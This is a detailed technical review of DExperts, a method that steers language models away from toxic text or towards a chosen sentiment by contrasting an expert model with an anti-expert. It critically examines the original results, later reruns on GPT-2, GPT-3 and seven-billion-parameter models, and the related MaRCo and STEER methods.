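Sampling from the non-toxic expert alone shows how much of the effect comes from comparing two models. This is the same expert that DExperts uses, but on its own its toxicity probability is 0.464, much closer to GPT-2's than to that of DExperts. Its perplexity is 40.61, so its text is also less fluent than the steered text. Fine-tuning on harmless comments evidently leaves much of what GPT-2 learned from the web in place. The expert is far more useful when DExperts subtracts the anti-expert's logits from the expert's, as one would expect if the errors and habits that the two models share cancel out.

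The anti-only variant replaces the expert with the base model to test whether the expert is necessary. This change raises toxicity probability from 0.128 to 0.191 and perplexity from 32.41 to 52.02, and lowers Dist-3 from 0.84 to 0.73. Liu and colleagues think the weaker contrast probably caused the loss of fluency and variety. They used α = 2 for this variant too, but another value would probably not have closed the gap, because a smaller α should raise toxicity probability further and a larger one should raise perplexity further.

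Even so, the anti-only variant had lower toxicity than every earlier method in the table. It was the best option available at the time for someone who had examples of toxic text but no matching harmless text.

DAPT and DExperts were nearly equal in fluency, with perplexities of 31.21 and 32.41, but DAPT's toxicity probability was 0.360, almost three times that of DExperts. DAPT trains only on nontoxic text, so the gap suggests that toxic examples help. But the two methods also used different training data. DAPT continued GPT-2's training on web documents with very low toxicity scores, while the experts in DExperts were trained on comments that people had labeled.

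GeDi is the method most similar to DExperts, and Liu and colleagues took its higher toxicity as evidence that combining models' probabilities directly works better than first converting them into the probability of a class. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the setups also differed in other ways. GeDi's guiding model was a medium-sized GPT-2 that its developers had already trained. It ran with their recommended settings, including an exponent of 30 and a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared. The penalty can push a model towards less likely words, so it may account for part of GeDi's high perplexity. The guiding model's size is unlikely to explain the difference between the methods, since DExperts did about as well with medium-sized experts as with large ones.

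PPLM barely reduced toxicity. Liu and colleagues retrained its classifier to fit GPT-2 Large and tried different step sizes and numbers of iterations, but they could test these settings on only twenty prompts. PPLM might have done better with more tuning.

### Human judgments

The automatic scores have a weakness that a larger sample wouldn't fix, because Jigsaw supplied both the comments that trained the experts and Perspective, the classifier that scored the output. The experts may therefore have learned the same notion of toxicity that Perspective measures, including its mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues, who reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, describe this kind of circularity as a general problem in the field. DAPT is an even clearer case than DExperts, because Perspective both selected its training documents and scored its output.

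Liu and colleagues therefore also ran a human evaluation. They compared DExperts with each of GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi on 120 of the prompts, using two pairs of continuations per prompt for each comparison, or 960 pairs in total. For each pair, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, chose which continuation was less toxic, which was more fluent and which followed better from the prompt. They could also rate the two as equal.

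In each of the four pairwise comparisons, the workers chose DExperts as less toxic more often than the alternative, but its margin over GPT-2 was only 10%. They found DExperts as fluent as GPT-2, so readers apparently don't notice the increase in perplexity from 25.45 to 32.41 in passages of 20 tokens.

The 10% margin in the human evaluation seems small next to the fall in toxicity probability from 52% to 13% because the two figures measure different things. Toxicity probability depends on the most toxic of 25 continuations, whereas the workers saw continuations drawn at random. At a rate of 2.9%, only about 7 of the 240 GPT-2 continuations they saw would have scored 0.5 or more, so in most pairs neither text was likely to be very toxic. If the margin means ten percentage points, it amounts to 24 pairs, more than the openly toxic continuations alone would explain, so the workers probably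 noticed milder differences too. The human result is the better guide to how much DExperts changes a single continuation of a harmless prompt. The automatic scores are more relevant to a service that produces millions of continuations and needs to reduce how often toxic ones occur.

### Steering GPT-3

Liu and colleagues also used the large expert and anti-expert to steer Ada, one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. OpenAI's interface provided probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, so DExperts was limited to those tokens. Average maximum toxicity fell from 0.525 to 0.293, and toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111.

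Both figures are slightly better than those for GPT-2, even though the experts were fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, not Ada. This is good evidence that the difference between two models can steer a third model that neither was fine-tuned from. The published results for Ada cover only toxicity, with no perplexity, diversity or human ratings, so the effect on fluency is unknown.

### After the classifier changed

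In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the published continuations with a newer version of Perspective. DAPT's toxicity relative to DExperts and the other baselines was lower than in the original results.

UDDIA, a method from 2022, turned out to be more toxic relative to the other methods. The UDDIA paper had compared its own recent scores with the other methods' scores from 2021, when the classifier rated text as more toxic, and this made UDDIA look better than it was.

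*Goodtriever* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) reports updated figures for the same 10,000 prompts. Its method uses the DExperts formula but replaces the expert and anti-expert with searches through stored collections of non-toxic and toxic text. The researchers rescored the old continuations from PPLM, DAPT and GeDi and reran DExperts from scratch.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity, 2021 | Average maximum toxicity, 2023 | Toxicity probability, 2021 | Toxicity probability, 2023 |
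|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.39 | 0.520 | 0.25 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.38 | 0.518 | 0.24 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.27 | 0.360 | 0.09 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.24 | 0.217 | 0.06 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.314 | 0.21 | 0.128 | 0.02 |

The order of the five methods is the same in both years. DExperts cut GPT-2's toxicity probability by 92% in the rerun, compared with 75% in 2021, but its lead over DAPT shrank from 23 percentage points to 7, and its lead over GeDi from 9 points to 4. It also reduced fluency less in the rerun. On a sample of 1,000 prompts, DExperts raised perplexity by 10%, from 24.66 to 27.15, compared with a 27% rise in 2021.

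The last row of the table combines two changes, a new run and a new classifier, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Still, a second team reproduced the main finding with its own code, which is stronger support than rescoring the old text. The rerun also shows that the test is now too easy to distinguish the best methods, since UDDIA and Goodtriever both have a toxicity probability of 0.04, only two percentage points above DExperts.

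Perspective is still available in early December 2026, but Jigsaw will close it at the end of the month. After that, any comparison between DExperts and a later method will have to score both with a different classifier.

### A replication with the original experts

Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, retested DExperts on GPT-2 Small, using the small expert and anti-expert that Liu and colleagues had released. DExperts reduced the share of continuations scoring 0.5 or more on Perspective from 4.2% to zero.

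The evidence doesn't support such a strong claim. The study used one continuation per prompt instead of 25, and it doesn't give the number of prompts. In the *Goodtriever* rerun, 2% of the prompts produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. If every continuation were equally and independently likely to be toxic, about one in 1,200 would be. At that rate, a test with one continuation for each of several hundred prompts would usually produce no toxic text, even though the method still fails occasionally.

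Surana and colleagues also changed the original settings, lowering α from 2 to 1.5 and adding a repetition penalty, because the text was repetitive at α = 2. Liu and colleagues had found almost no loss of diversity at that value, with both small and large experts. Surana and colleagues measured neither diversity nor perplexity, so their results can't establish how serious the repetition was or what caused it.

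In a further test, the same system continued prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements that express prejudice against 13 minority groups, mostly without slurs or swearing. Of these continuations, 1.5% scored 0.5 or more. Surana and colleagues conclude that DExperts is brittle against implicit hate speech because its anti-expert learned mainly from openly toxic comments. The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't report how often unsteered GPT-2 produces toxic continuations of the same prompts. That rate could be well above 4.2%, in which case DExperts might be removing most of the toxicity on ToxiGen as well. The continuations were also longer, with up to 30 tokens instead of 20, so each one had more chance of containing something toxic.

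On the other hand, the 1.5% figure is probably too low. Hartmann and colleagues point to evidence that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech, because recognizing it takes background knowledge. The chance of seeing toxic text also grows with the number of continuations. If each continuation has a 1.5% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would be up to 31%.

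### Larger models

In 2025 and 2026, two other teams ran DExperts on models with about seven billion parameters as a baseline for their own detoxification methods. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) used the anti-only variant in *UniDetox*. For each base model, they trained a toxic version on hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. They generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each ToxiGen example and scored them with Detoxify, an openly available classifier.

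Detoxify was trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions, but the anti-experts in this study were trained on a separate dataset. This makes the test more demanding than the 2021 experiment, in which the method and the classifier had more in common.

The table gives the results for prompts about physical and mental disabilities, a category absent from the anti-experts' training data. The perplexities were computed with LLaMA2-7B, so they aren't comparable with those from 2021.

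| Base model | Toxicity probability, unsteered | Toxicity probability, anti-only | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, anti-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.41 | 0.35 | 17.28 | 18.12 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.82 | 0.65 | 17.30 | 28.19 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.53 | 0.25 | 10.69 | 28.71 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 8.56 | 9.91 |

Toxicity fell for all four models, but by less than in the 2021 experiment, where the anti-only variant cut toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.191. Falcon-7B had the largest reduction, but its perplexity nearly tripled. For the categories that the anti-experts were trained on, toxicity probability fell from 0.60 to 0.30 on Falcon-7B and from 0.58 to 0.45 on LLaMA2-7B. These reductions are about as large as those in the table, so the anti-experts had learned more than insults for particular groups. MMLU accuracy changed by at most about two percentage points.

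The differences between models partly reflect how Lu and colleagues chose the steering strength. To compare methods at similar fluency, they looked for the strength that lowered each model's toxicity most while keeping perplexity within 10% of the highest value their own method produced. For Falcon-7B, that value was 31.61 in the final test, so DExperts could raise perplexity considerably. For LLaMA2-7B, it was only 9.04, which implies a limit of about 9.9, and DExperts reached 9.91. A higher strength would probably have reduced LLaMA2's toxicity further. The rule doesn't explain every result, though, since the perplexity of 28.19 for OPT-6.7B is well above the limit that the final test results imply.

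The effect of a given strength on perplexity also depended on the model. At a strength of 1.8, perplexity rose to 69.27 on GPT-2 XL but only to 25.92 on OPT-6.7B.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, tested the same four models with ToxiGen and Detoxify and got similar results. For categories included in the training data, toxicity probability fell from 0.59 to 0.45 on LLaMA2-7B, from 0.79 to 0.60 on OPT-6.7B and from 0.59 to 0.29 on Falcon-7B. Perplexity rose from 7.46 to 10.57 on LLaMA2-7B, from 16.67 to 26.71 on OPT-6.7B and from 10.72 to 28.19 on Falcon-7B. They describe DExperts as using both a detoxified model and a toxic one, so they may have used the full method.

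Shao and colleagues report a fall from 0.54 to 0.48 for GPT-2 XL. Their perplexity, diversity and MMLU accuracy for this model are identical to those of Lu and colleagues, so the result may not come from an independent rerun. The two studies' figures for the three larger models differ slightly, as expected from separate runs.

Both teams were promoting a rival method and had little reason to make DExperts perform as well as possible. Lu and colleagues left out the expert, which had greatly improved fluency in 2021. Their results therefore probably underestimate what the full method could do on a larger model, although a well-matched expert might help less there than it did on GPT-2.

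As another baseline, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-6.7B on text sampled from GPT-2 XL, without filtering out toxic passages or using an anti-expert. On the disability prompts, this lowered OPT's toxicity probability from 0.82 to 0.59, more than the anti-only variant did, and gave a perplexity of 21.37, compared with 28.19 for the anti-only variant. OPT was by far the most toxic of the four models, so even GPT-2's unfiltered text was an improvement. On LLaMA2-7B, the same fine-tuning lowered toxicity probability only from 0.49 to 0.47, while the anti-only variant lowered it to 0.35.

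## Sentiment results and rewriting

Sentiment control requires text with a particular sentiment, whereas detoxification succeeds with any harmless continuation. With GPT-2 Large again as the base model, DExperts could make almost all continuations of neutral prompts positive or negative on demand. It was much less successful at producing positive continuations of negative prompts. Rewriting a sentence is harder still, because the new version should also keep the original meaning.

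### The sentiment experiment

Liu and colleagues trained the sentiment models on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains film reviews that people rated from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). They trained the positive model on 4,963 reviews rated 4 or 5, and the negative model on 4,650 reviews rated 1 or 2. Both datasets are small, and the reviews average about 23 tokens. Setting the steering strength α to 3.2 makes the text more positive, while setting it to −3.2 makes the text more negative.

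The prompts came from ordinary web pages, to test whether the method works outside film reviews. Liu and colleagues took 100,000 sentence openings of 4 to 10 tokens, had GPT-2 Large write 25 continuations of each, and used a classifier from the company Hugging Face to label every continuation positive or negative. From the results they built three sets:

- 5,000 neutral prompts, with 12 or 13 positive continuations out of 25
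- 2,500 negative prompts, with none
- 2,500 positive prompts, with 24 or 25

DExperts steered neutral prompts towards both positive and negative text, positive prompts only towards negative text, and negative prompts only towards positive text. The table shows the results of steering towards positive text.

| Method | Positive continuations, neutral prompts | Positive continuations, negative prompts | Perplexity |
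|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.28 |
| PPLM | 52.7% | 8.7% | 142.11 |
| DExperts, anti-only | 60.7% | 4.4% | 46.00 |
| CTRL | 61.8% | 18.9% | 43.79 |
| DAPT | 77.2% | 14.2% | 30.52 |
| Positive expert alone | 79.8% | 43.8% | 64.32 |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% | 58.41 |
| DExperts, large experts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.83 |

When steered toward negative sentiment on neutral prompts, DExperts produced only 3.8% positive continuations, compared with 8.7% for GeDi and 24.3% for the negative expert alone. Diversity hardly changed with either positive or negative steering. Fluency declined more than in the detoxification experiment, though, with perplexity rising by 57% under positive steering compared with 27% for detoxification.

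GPT-2 scores zero on negative prompts partly because of how Liu and colleagues chose the prompts. The score is exactly zero over 62,500 continuations, so they almost certainly reported the same continuations they had used to select the prompts. A prompt that GPT-2 continues positively 4% of the time still has a 36% chance of yielding 25 negative continuations in a row and so being selected. The set probably includes many such prompts, in which case a fresh run of GPT-2 would produce a few percent of positive text.

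The rival methods failed in different ways. CTRL learned sentiment from Amazon reviews, and its sentiment control worked poorly on other web text. DAPT, trained on the most positive 2% of a web corpus, stayed fluent but had little success steering negative prompts toward positive continuations. PPLM's high perplexity came from occasional degenerate continuations, and Liu and colleagues lacked the resources to tune it for this task. GeDi's models were trained on IMDb film reviews. Retraining them on the same reviews as DExperts made GeDi slightly worse, so the choice of reviews doesn't explain its lower scores.

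### Why the expert drifts and the difference doesn't

On negative prompts, the positive expert alone produced more positive continuations than DExperts (43.8% against 36.4%), largely by changing the subject. Fine-tuning on film reviews made it more likely to write about films as well as to be positive, so it tends to steer any text towards films, which doesn't fit a prompt about politics, for example. Its perplexity of 64.32 is more than twice GPT-2's.

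The change of subject may also inflate its score. Once the text turns to a film, the gloomy opening no longer matters much. The classifier was also trained on the same collection of film reviews, so this text closely resembles its training data.

DExperts uses the same expert but avoids most of the drift, because the negative model is also trained on film reviews and the two models' shared tendency to produce text about films cancels out. Small differences between the two sets of reviews can still affect the output. If favorable reviews mentioned "performances" twice as often as unfavorable ones, a strength of 3.2 would multiply the word's weight by 2 to the power of 3.2, or about nine. Truncation reduces this risk somewhat, since GPT-2 will rarely give "performances" a high enough probability to be kept in a sentence about automation.

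### Away from negative is not towards positive

The anti-only variant, which uses the base model in place of the expert, was the second-best method at reducing toxicity. For positive steering, it subtracts only the model trained on negative film reviews, and it produced 4.4% positive text on negative prompts. Given how the prompts were selected, this may be no better than unsteered GPT-2.

Liu and colleagues used a lower strength for this variant, α = 2, but the comparison is still fair because the variant's perplexity was already 46.00, about the same as that of full DExperts at α = 3.2. With a similar loss of fluency, full DExperts produced eight times as much positive text.

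Their explanation is that steering away from negative sentiment gives too little guidance towards positive sentiment. Most text is harmless, so a model that avoids toxic words will usually produce harmless ones, but most text that differs from a bad film review is not praise. A news report about a flood looks nothing like a bad review, so subtracting the anti-expert does little to make the next grim detail less likely. The variant may even suppress praise. A word such as "delightful" could well be more common in bad film reviews than on the average web page, and subtracting the anti-expert would then make it less likely.

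### Why negative steering works better

DExperts made 64% of continuations of positive prompts negative, but only 36% of continuations of negative prompts positive. Liu and colleagues suspect that it is easier to turn a positive opening negative than the reverse. If that were the whole explanation, every method should show the same gap. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the target sentiment.

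| Method | Negative prompt, steered to positive | Positive prompt, steered to negative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0% | 1% |
| DExperts, anti-only | 4% | 6% |
| PPLM | 9% | 10% |
| DAPT | 14% | 13% |
| CTRL | 19% | 21% |
| Single expert | 44% | 38% |
| GeDi | 27% | 60% |
| DExperts, large experts | 36% | 64% |

Only DExperts and GeDi, the two methods that compare wanted text with unwanted text, are much better at negative steering than at positive steering. A single expert is slightly better at positive steering.

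One possible reason is that DExperts must choose among words to which GPT-2 already assigns high probability. After a cheerful opening, these usually include "but" or "not", either of which can begin a negative turn. There may be fewer short ways to turn a gloomy opening positive. A single expert avoids the problem in both directions by changing the subject. Nobody has tested this explanation. The selection rule also contributed a little, since a negative prompt needed all 25 continuations to be negative, while a positive prompt needed only 24 of 25 to be positive.

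The human evaluation compared DExperts with GPT-2 and four other methods on 30 prompts of each kind, giving 1,200 pairs of continuations. Three workers judged each pair. When the task was to turn positive prompts negative, they rated DExperts better than GPT-2, CTRL, DAPT and PPLM 62% to 78% of the time. GeDi came close to DExperts on sentiment, but its text was much less fluent and less relevant to the prompt.

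Workers preferred DExperts to every alternative on sentiment, fluency and relevance when the task was to continue negative prompts with positive text. They also found it more fluent than unsteered GPT-2, although DExperts had higher perplexity. Each comparison used only 60 pairs, so small differences mean little. The results do show that readers noticed the gains in sentiment, and that the gains didn't depend on a classifier trained on the same film reviews as the experts.

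### Choosing the strength

A user can choose how strongly to steer by changing α, without retraining. Liu and colleagues varied α from −3.4 to 3.4 on 1,000 neutral prompts and found a smooth trade-off between sentiment and fluency. Moving α further from zero in either direction increased both the target sentiment and perplexity. They chose 3.2 because beyond roughly that point each further loss of fluency brought a smaller gain in the target sentiment. They suggest that the right strength might depend on the application, from a merely friendly chatbot to an aggressively upbeat sales pitch.

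The two settings' continuations of "Trust in automation can only evolve from" illustrate the difference. At α = −2, the text raises a doubt that a reasonable writer might have, that people cannot truly trust automation once they depend on it. At α = −3.2, the text reads as hostile, claiming that trust evolves from "bad thinking" and that automation will fail because its logic is "incoherent and artificial".

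### A retest without steering

A retest by Lorandi and Belz (2026), *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, appeared to contradict these results. They ran twelve methods under common conditions and scored sentiment with three classifiers. On the neutral prompts from 2021, DExperts reached the target sentiment 50.5% of the time, compared with 95.4% originally.

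The steering was almost certainly switched off, because the settings that Lorandi and Belz list for DExperts include α = 0, which means no steering. The scores are also what an unsteered model would get: all three classifiers gave DExperts between 50.3% and 50.5%. For each prompt, Lorandi and Belz requested one positive and one negative text and averaged the success rates. A model that ignores the request and writes positive text 70% of the time succeeds on 70% of the positive requests and 30% of the negative ones, and the average is 50% whatever the model's natural tendency.

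The prompts and classifiers can't explain the drop, since DisCup, another method for steering GPT-2 Large, scored 92.2% on the same prompts, close to its original 94.3%. The retest is therefore not evidence against DExperts.

A sentiment score can depend heavily on the classifier used. GeDi's success rate was 95.0% and 97.6% when measured with two classifiers trained on film reviews, but 81.0% with one trained on Yelp reviews. The 2021 figures for DExperts come from a single film-review classifier, so another classifier could have given noticeably different percentages.

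### From continuing to rewriting

Liu and colleagues also tried to use DExperts to change the sentiment of an existing sentence. They replaced GPT-2 as the base model with BART, which is trained to restore damaged text and can therefore reproduce a sentence it is given. BART received both the original sentence and the rewrite so far, while the GPT-2 sentiment models received only the rewrite.

There are three published examples. Steering towards negative sentiment turned "Oatmilk is tasty and good for the environment" into "Oatmilk is toxic and bad for the environment", a clean reversal. It also turned a sentence about loving to watch cats play with yarn into one about loving to watch them play with rotten cereal, which is unpleasant but still says "love". The third attempt failed more seriously. Steering towards positive sentiment turned "Great food but horrible staff and very very rude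 workers!" into "A very nice restaurant", which drops both the complaint about the staff and the praise for the food.

The difficulty arises partly because the two sentiment models don't receive the original text as input, so they can't raise a word's probability for preserving its meaning. The task is also partly contradictory, since a complaint about rude staff has no positive version that makes the same claim. Liu and colleagues called the system preliminary and concluded that rewriting would need further innovation.

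### MaRCo

Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo*, returned to rewriting with a method that first decides which words to reconsider. MaRCo, short for "mask and replace with context", uses three copies of BART. One serves as the base model, while the expert and the anti-expert are fine-tuned on non-toxic and toxic comments from Jigsaw's competition. It works as follows:

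1. MaRCo hides one word of the sentence at a time, and the expert and anti-expert each predict what belongs in the gap.
2. It measures how far apart the two predictions are, using the average of the Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions.
3. It divides each word's distance by the sentence's mean distance and masks every word that scores above 1.2.
4. It writes the sentence anew, token by token, from softmax(z + α₁z⁺ − α₂z⁻). The base model sees the original sentence, while the expert and anti-expert see the masked version.

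If the distances for a five-word sentence are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0, their mean is 0.3. The last word then scores 3.3 and the others at most 0.7, so MaRCo masks only the last. Because the threshold is relative to the mean, even a harmless sentence will usually have a masked word. This does limited damage because the base model still receives the original word and can restore it unless the other two models together outweigh it.

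Unlike DExperts, MaRCo gives the expert and the anti-expert separate weights. The paper lists an expert weight of 1.5 and anti-expert weights from 4.25 to 5, but these labels are probably swapped. At an unmasked position, all three models should give the original word a high probability. Even with the smallest listed anti-expert weight, the weights add up to −1.75 (1 for the base model, 1.5 for the expert and −4.25 for the anti-expert). If each model made the original word 1,000 times as likely as an alternative, the formula would therefore make it far less likely than that alternative. MaRCo could then hardly copy a sentence, yet it clearly does.

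Hallinan and colleagues tested MaRCo on three sets of offensive text, most of it subtler than the comments the models were trained on. One set came from a blog where people post microaggressions (slighting remarks) they have encountered, and another from a Reddit forum on the same subject. The third, DynaHate, contains hate speech that people wrote to get past a classifier. They compared MaRCo with CondBERT and ParaGeDi. CondBERT finds toxic words with a classifier that gives each word a fixed weight, then uses a language model to replace them. ParaGeDi paraphrases the whole sentence, guided by a model like GeDi's. The table shows average toxicity as scored by Perspective API.

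| Text | Microaggressions blog | Reddit forum | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.272 | 0.344 | 0.578 |
| ParaGeDi | 0.172 | 0.192 | 0.323 |
| CondBERT | 0.148 | 0.190 | 0.293 |
| MaRCo | 0.141 | 0.186 | 0.277 |

MaRCo had the lowest toxicity on all three sets, but its lead over CondBERT was small, and the Reddit set contained only 114 sentences. Its advantage in fluency was larger. On the blog set, its rewrites had a perplexity of 39, compared with 89 for CondBERT and 121 for ParaGeDi. CondBERT's rewrites stayed slightly closer to the original meaning according to BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity.

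The difference in toxicity was larger in human ratings than in Perspective scores. Human judges rated MaRCo's version as less toxic than CondBERT's 2.2 times as often as the reverse, and less toxic than ParaGeDi's 1.9 times as often. The margin was widest on the two sets of microaggressions. Comparing two language models in context can flag a word that is harmless in itself, which a list of toxic words would miss. In one sentence that alludes to slavery, MaRCo removed the word "cotton", while the other two methods left it in.

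Rewriting often removed a sentence's point along with its offense. "Your brother is such a girl!" became "Your brother is such a great guy!", which turns an insult into a compliment. "All these Orientals are the same" became "All of these things are the same". BERTScore compares the whole meaning of the two sentences, including the part that a rewrite is supposed to remove, so it doesn't show whether such a change is a fault. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge that toxic and non-toxic meaning are hard to separate, and that a system could play down what members of marginalized groups write if it gets this wrong.

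### Later tests and a different use

An independent comparison in *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (Bhan et al., 2024) ranked MaRCo, CondBERT and ParaGeDi differently on text from the same three sources. A toxicity classifier labeled 70% to 82% of MaRCo's rewrites non-toxic, depending on the source, compared with 92% to 98% of CondBERT's and 90% to 92% of ParaGeDi's. Five annotators who ranked the rewrites of 60 texts also found CondBERT's the least toxic on DynaHate and the microaggressions blog.

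Bhan and colleagues were promoting their own method, but they had no obvious reason to favor CondBERT over MaRCo. They rewrote only texts already classified as toxic, which may have left fewer of the subtle cases where MaRCo does best. MaRCo's lead in detoxification seems to depend on which texts are rewritten and how toxicity is judged. They did confirm that MaRCo is fluent, since its rewrites had lower perplexity than the originals on all three sources, while CondBERT's had higher.

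In *STEER*, Hallinan, Brahman and colleagues (2023) used DExperts to generate training data, where bad rewrites matter less because they can be filtered out. They wanted one model that could rewrite text in any of eleven styles, such as Shakespeare, song lyrics or tweets, but had no paired examples to train it on. To make them, they used the DExperts formula with a paraphrasing model as the base model, a model of the target style as the expert, and a model of the source style as the anti-expert. They generated far more rewrites than they needed, scored each from 0 to 1 for style, fluency and similarity of meaning, and kept only those with the highest product of the three scores. A rewrite that lost its meaning, like the one about the restaurant, would score poorly on similarity and probably be discarded.

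STEER then improved the model with reinforcement learning, using the same scores as the reward. The final 775-million-parameter model averaged 34.3 out of 100 on the product of the three scores. The best result for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with ten examples in its prompt, was 14.7. The comparison favors STEER because its model was trained to maximize the scores used in the test, while GPT-3 had only the examples in its prompt. A score of 34.3 is also well short of perfect, since it corresponds to about 0.7 out of 1 on each of the three scales.

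## How large the experts must be and what data they need

In the main detoxification test, the expert and anti-expert were each as large as the base model, GPT-2 Large, and were trained on 102 million tokens of comments. Experts and anti-experts a sixth of that size do about as well, and training on only a few hundred comments gives most of the reduction in toxicity. Later methods do not use fine-tuned experts. Goodtriever looks up similar passages in stored text, and DetoxiGen puts a short trained prefix in front of the base model's input.

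### Three sizes of expert

Liu and colleagues also built expert and anti-expert pairs from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million), and used them to steer the same 774-million-parameter base model.

| Size of each expert | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity, detoxification | Negative prompts continued positively | Perplexity, positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
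| 124 million | 0.302 | 38.20 | 31.6% | 42.08 |
| 355 million | 0.307 | 32.51 | 33.2% | 43.19 |
| 774 million | 0.314 | 32.41 | 36.4% | 45.83 |

In detoxification, the smallest pair gave the lowest toxicity but the least fluent text. In positive steering, the smallest pair gave the most fluent text but steered negative prompts least effectively. Negative steering followed the same pattern. From the smallest pair to the largest, 55%, 60% and 64% of the continuations of positive prompts were negative. Size made almost no difference on neutral prompts.

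These figures suggest that a pair with a sixth of the base model's parameters is enough. Every size ran at the same steering strength, α = 2 for toxicity and 3.2 for sentiment, so the figures don't show that small experts are better at detoxification or worse at sentiment. If the large sentiment models differ more in the probabilities they give a word, they steer more strongly at the same α, which would explain why they changed more continuations and raised perplexity more.

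A fair comparison would tune α for each size and compare results at equal perplexity. A lower α would probably make output from the smallest toxicity pair more fluent but more toxic, which could leave that pair level with the largest or behind it. The toxicity differences are also small. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation was 11.8% for the smallest pair and 12.8% for the largest, a gap that chance could explain.

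Smaller experts train much faster. On a single GPU, tuning the toxicity pair took about 3 hours at the smallest size, 8 at the middle size and 16 at the largest. Most of that time was spent training on the harmless comments, which outnumber the toxic ones nine to one. The sentiment pair, with only about 110,000 tokens on each side, took one minute at the smallest size and six at the largest.

### A few hundred comments

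To find out how much text the toxicity pair needs, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 Large expert and anti-expert on each of five amounts: 40,960, 204,800, 1.02 million, 5.12 million and 10.24 million tokens. They trained each pair for a single pass and tested it on 1,000 prompts.

The smallest training set has about 650 comments, less than 0.4% of the full toxic set, and tuning on it takes about three minutes on one GPU. An expert and anti-expert tuned with this little data lowered average maximum toxicity from 0.527 to roughly the level of GeDi, the strongest earlier method, which scored 0.363. More data lowered toxicity further, but with diminishing returns. The full set brought it to 0.314, so 650 comments were enough for about three quarters of the reduction.

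One likely reason is that GPT-2's web training data already included plenty of abuse, so fine-tuning only has to make the model produce it more often. The result is most useful to someone with an unusual definition of harmful language, who could label a few hundred examples by hand. But Liu and colleagues report only toxicity for these pairs, so the effect of so little data on fluency and variety is unknown.

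### What kind of text

The expert and anti-expert should be trained on text from the same kind of source, so that the features they share cancel out. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses word counts to find the tokens most typical of toxic and non-toxic text in RealToxicityPrompts. Besides obscenities, the toxic list includes "you", "her", "black" and "woman", while the non-toxic list includes "government", "million", "company" and "announced". The toxic text is evidently more personal, and the non-toxic text reads like business news. Experts trained on these two sets would therefore differ in subject as well as in toxicity, and could steer a conversation towards business topics.

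The labels matter too, but nobody seems to have measured how much. Liu and colleagues tried only one threshold, counting a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators marked it toxic. A stricter threshold might give a clearer contrast between toxic and non-toxic comments but would leave fewer comments to train on.

The expert and anti-expert don't need any particular balance of training text. The main pair had nine times as much harmless text as toxic text, and the pairs in the data experiment apparently had equal amounts, but both kinds reduced toxicity. The choice of text can still affect quality. When Pozzobon and colleagues reran DExperts on their Goodtriever comments, average maximum toxicity stayed at 0.21, but Dist-3, which measures the variety of three-word sequences, fell from 0.84 to 0.66. Perplexity also fell, from 27.15 to 23.11, and the two drops together suggest repetitive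 text. The cause is unclear because their collection had less than half as much harmless text as the 2021 one and its comments were about half as long.

The range of subjects in the unwanted text also matters. In another test, Pozzobon and colleagues collected 1,284 to 2,389 toxic comments on each of five subjects (politics, Muslims, race, LGBTQ people and Christians). They used 200 toxic comments per subject as prompts, which made the test harder than one with the harmless prompts used in 2021.

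| Model | Average maximum toxicity |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.63 |
| DExperts, anti-expert tuned on one subject after another | 0.46 |
| DExperts, anti-expert tuned on all five subjects together | 0.37 |
| DExperts, trained on the full set of comments | 0.32 |

Tuning the anti-expert on fewer than 10,000 toxic comments on the right subjects achieved most of the effect of tuning it on the full collection. Tuning it on one subject after another was much less effective, probably because each round of training partly erased the effect of the previous one. Anyone extending the anti-expert to a new kind of abuse should therefore retrain it on the old examples as well.

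An anti-expert that Lu and colleagues trained on 25,150 examples of hate speech also generalized to groups missing from its training text.

### Looking text up instead of training

Goodtriever, the method from the 2023 rerun, avoids training altogether. It runs the base model once over a collection of toxic comments and once over a collection of harmless ones. For every position in the text, it stores a vector, which is the base model's internal representation of the words so far, together with the token that came next. During generation, it works as follows:

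1. The base model computes the vector for the text so far, along with its usual logits.
2. Goodtriever finds the 1,024 stored vectors closest to it in each collection.
3. Each of these neighbors votes for the token that followed it, with a weight of exp(−d/T), where d is its distance and T is a temperature, usually 100.
4. The rescaled votes give two next-token distributions, which take the places of the expert and the anti-expert in the DExperts formula, again with α = 2.

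Suppose the toxic collection returned only three neighbors, two followed by "her" at distances of 100 and 200, and one followed by "his" at 200. Their weights are 0.37, 0.14 and 0.14, so "her" gets a probability of 79% and "his" gets 21%. At a temperature of 1,000, distance would matter less and "her" would get 68%.

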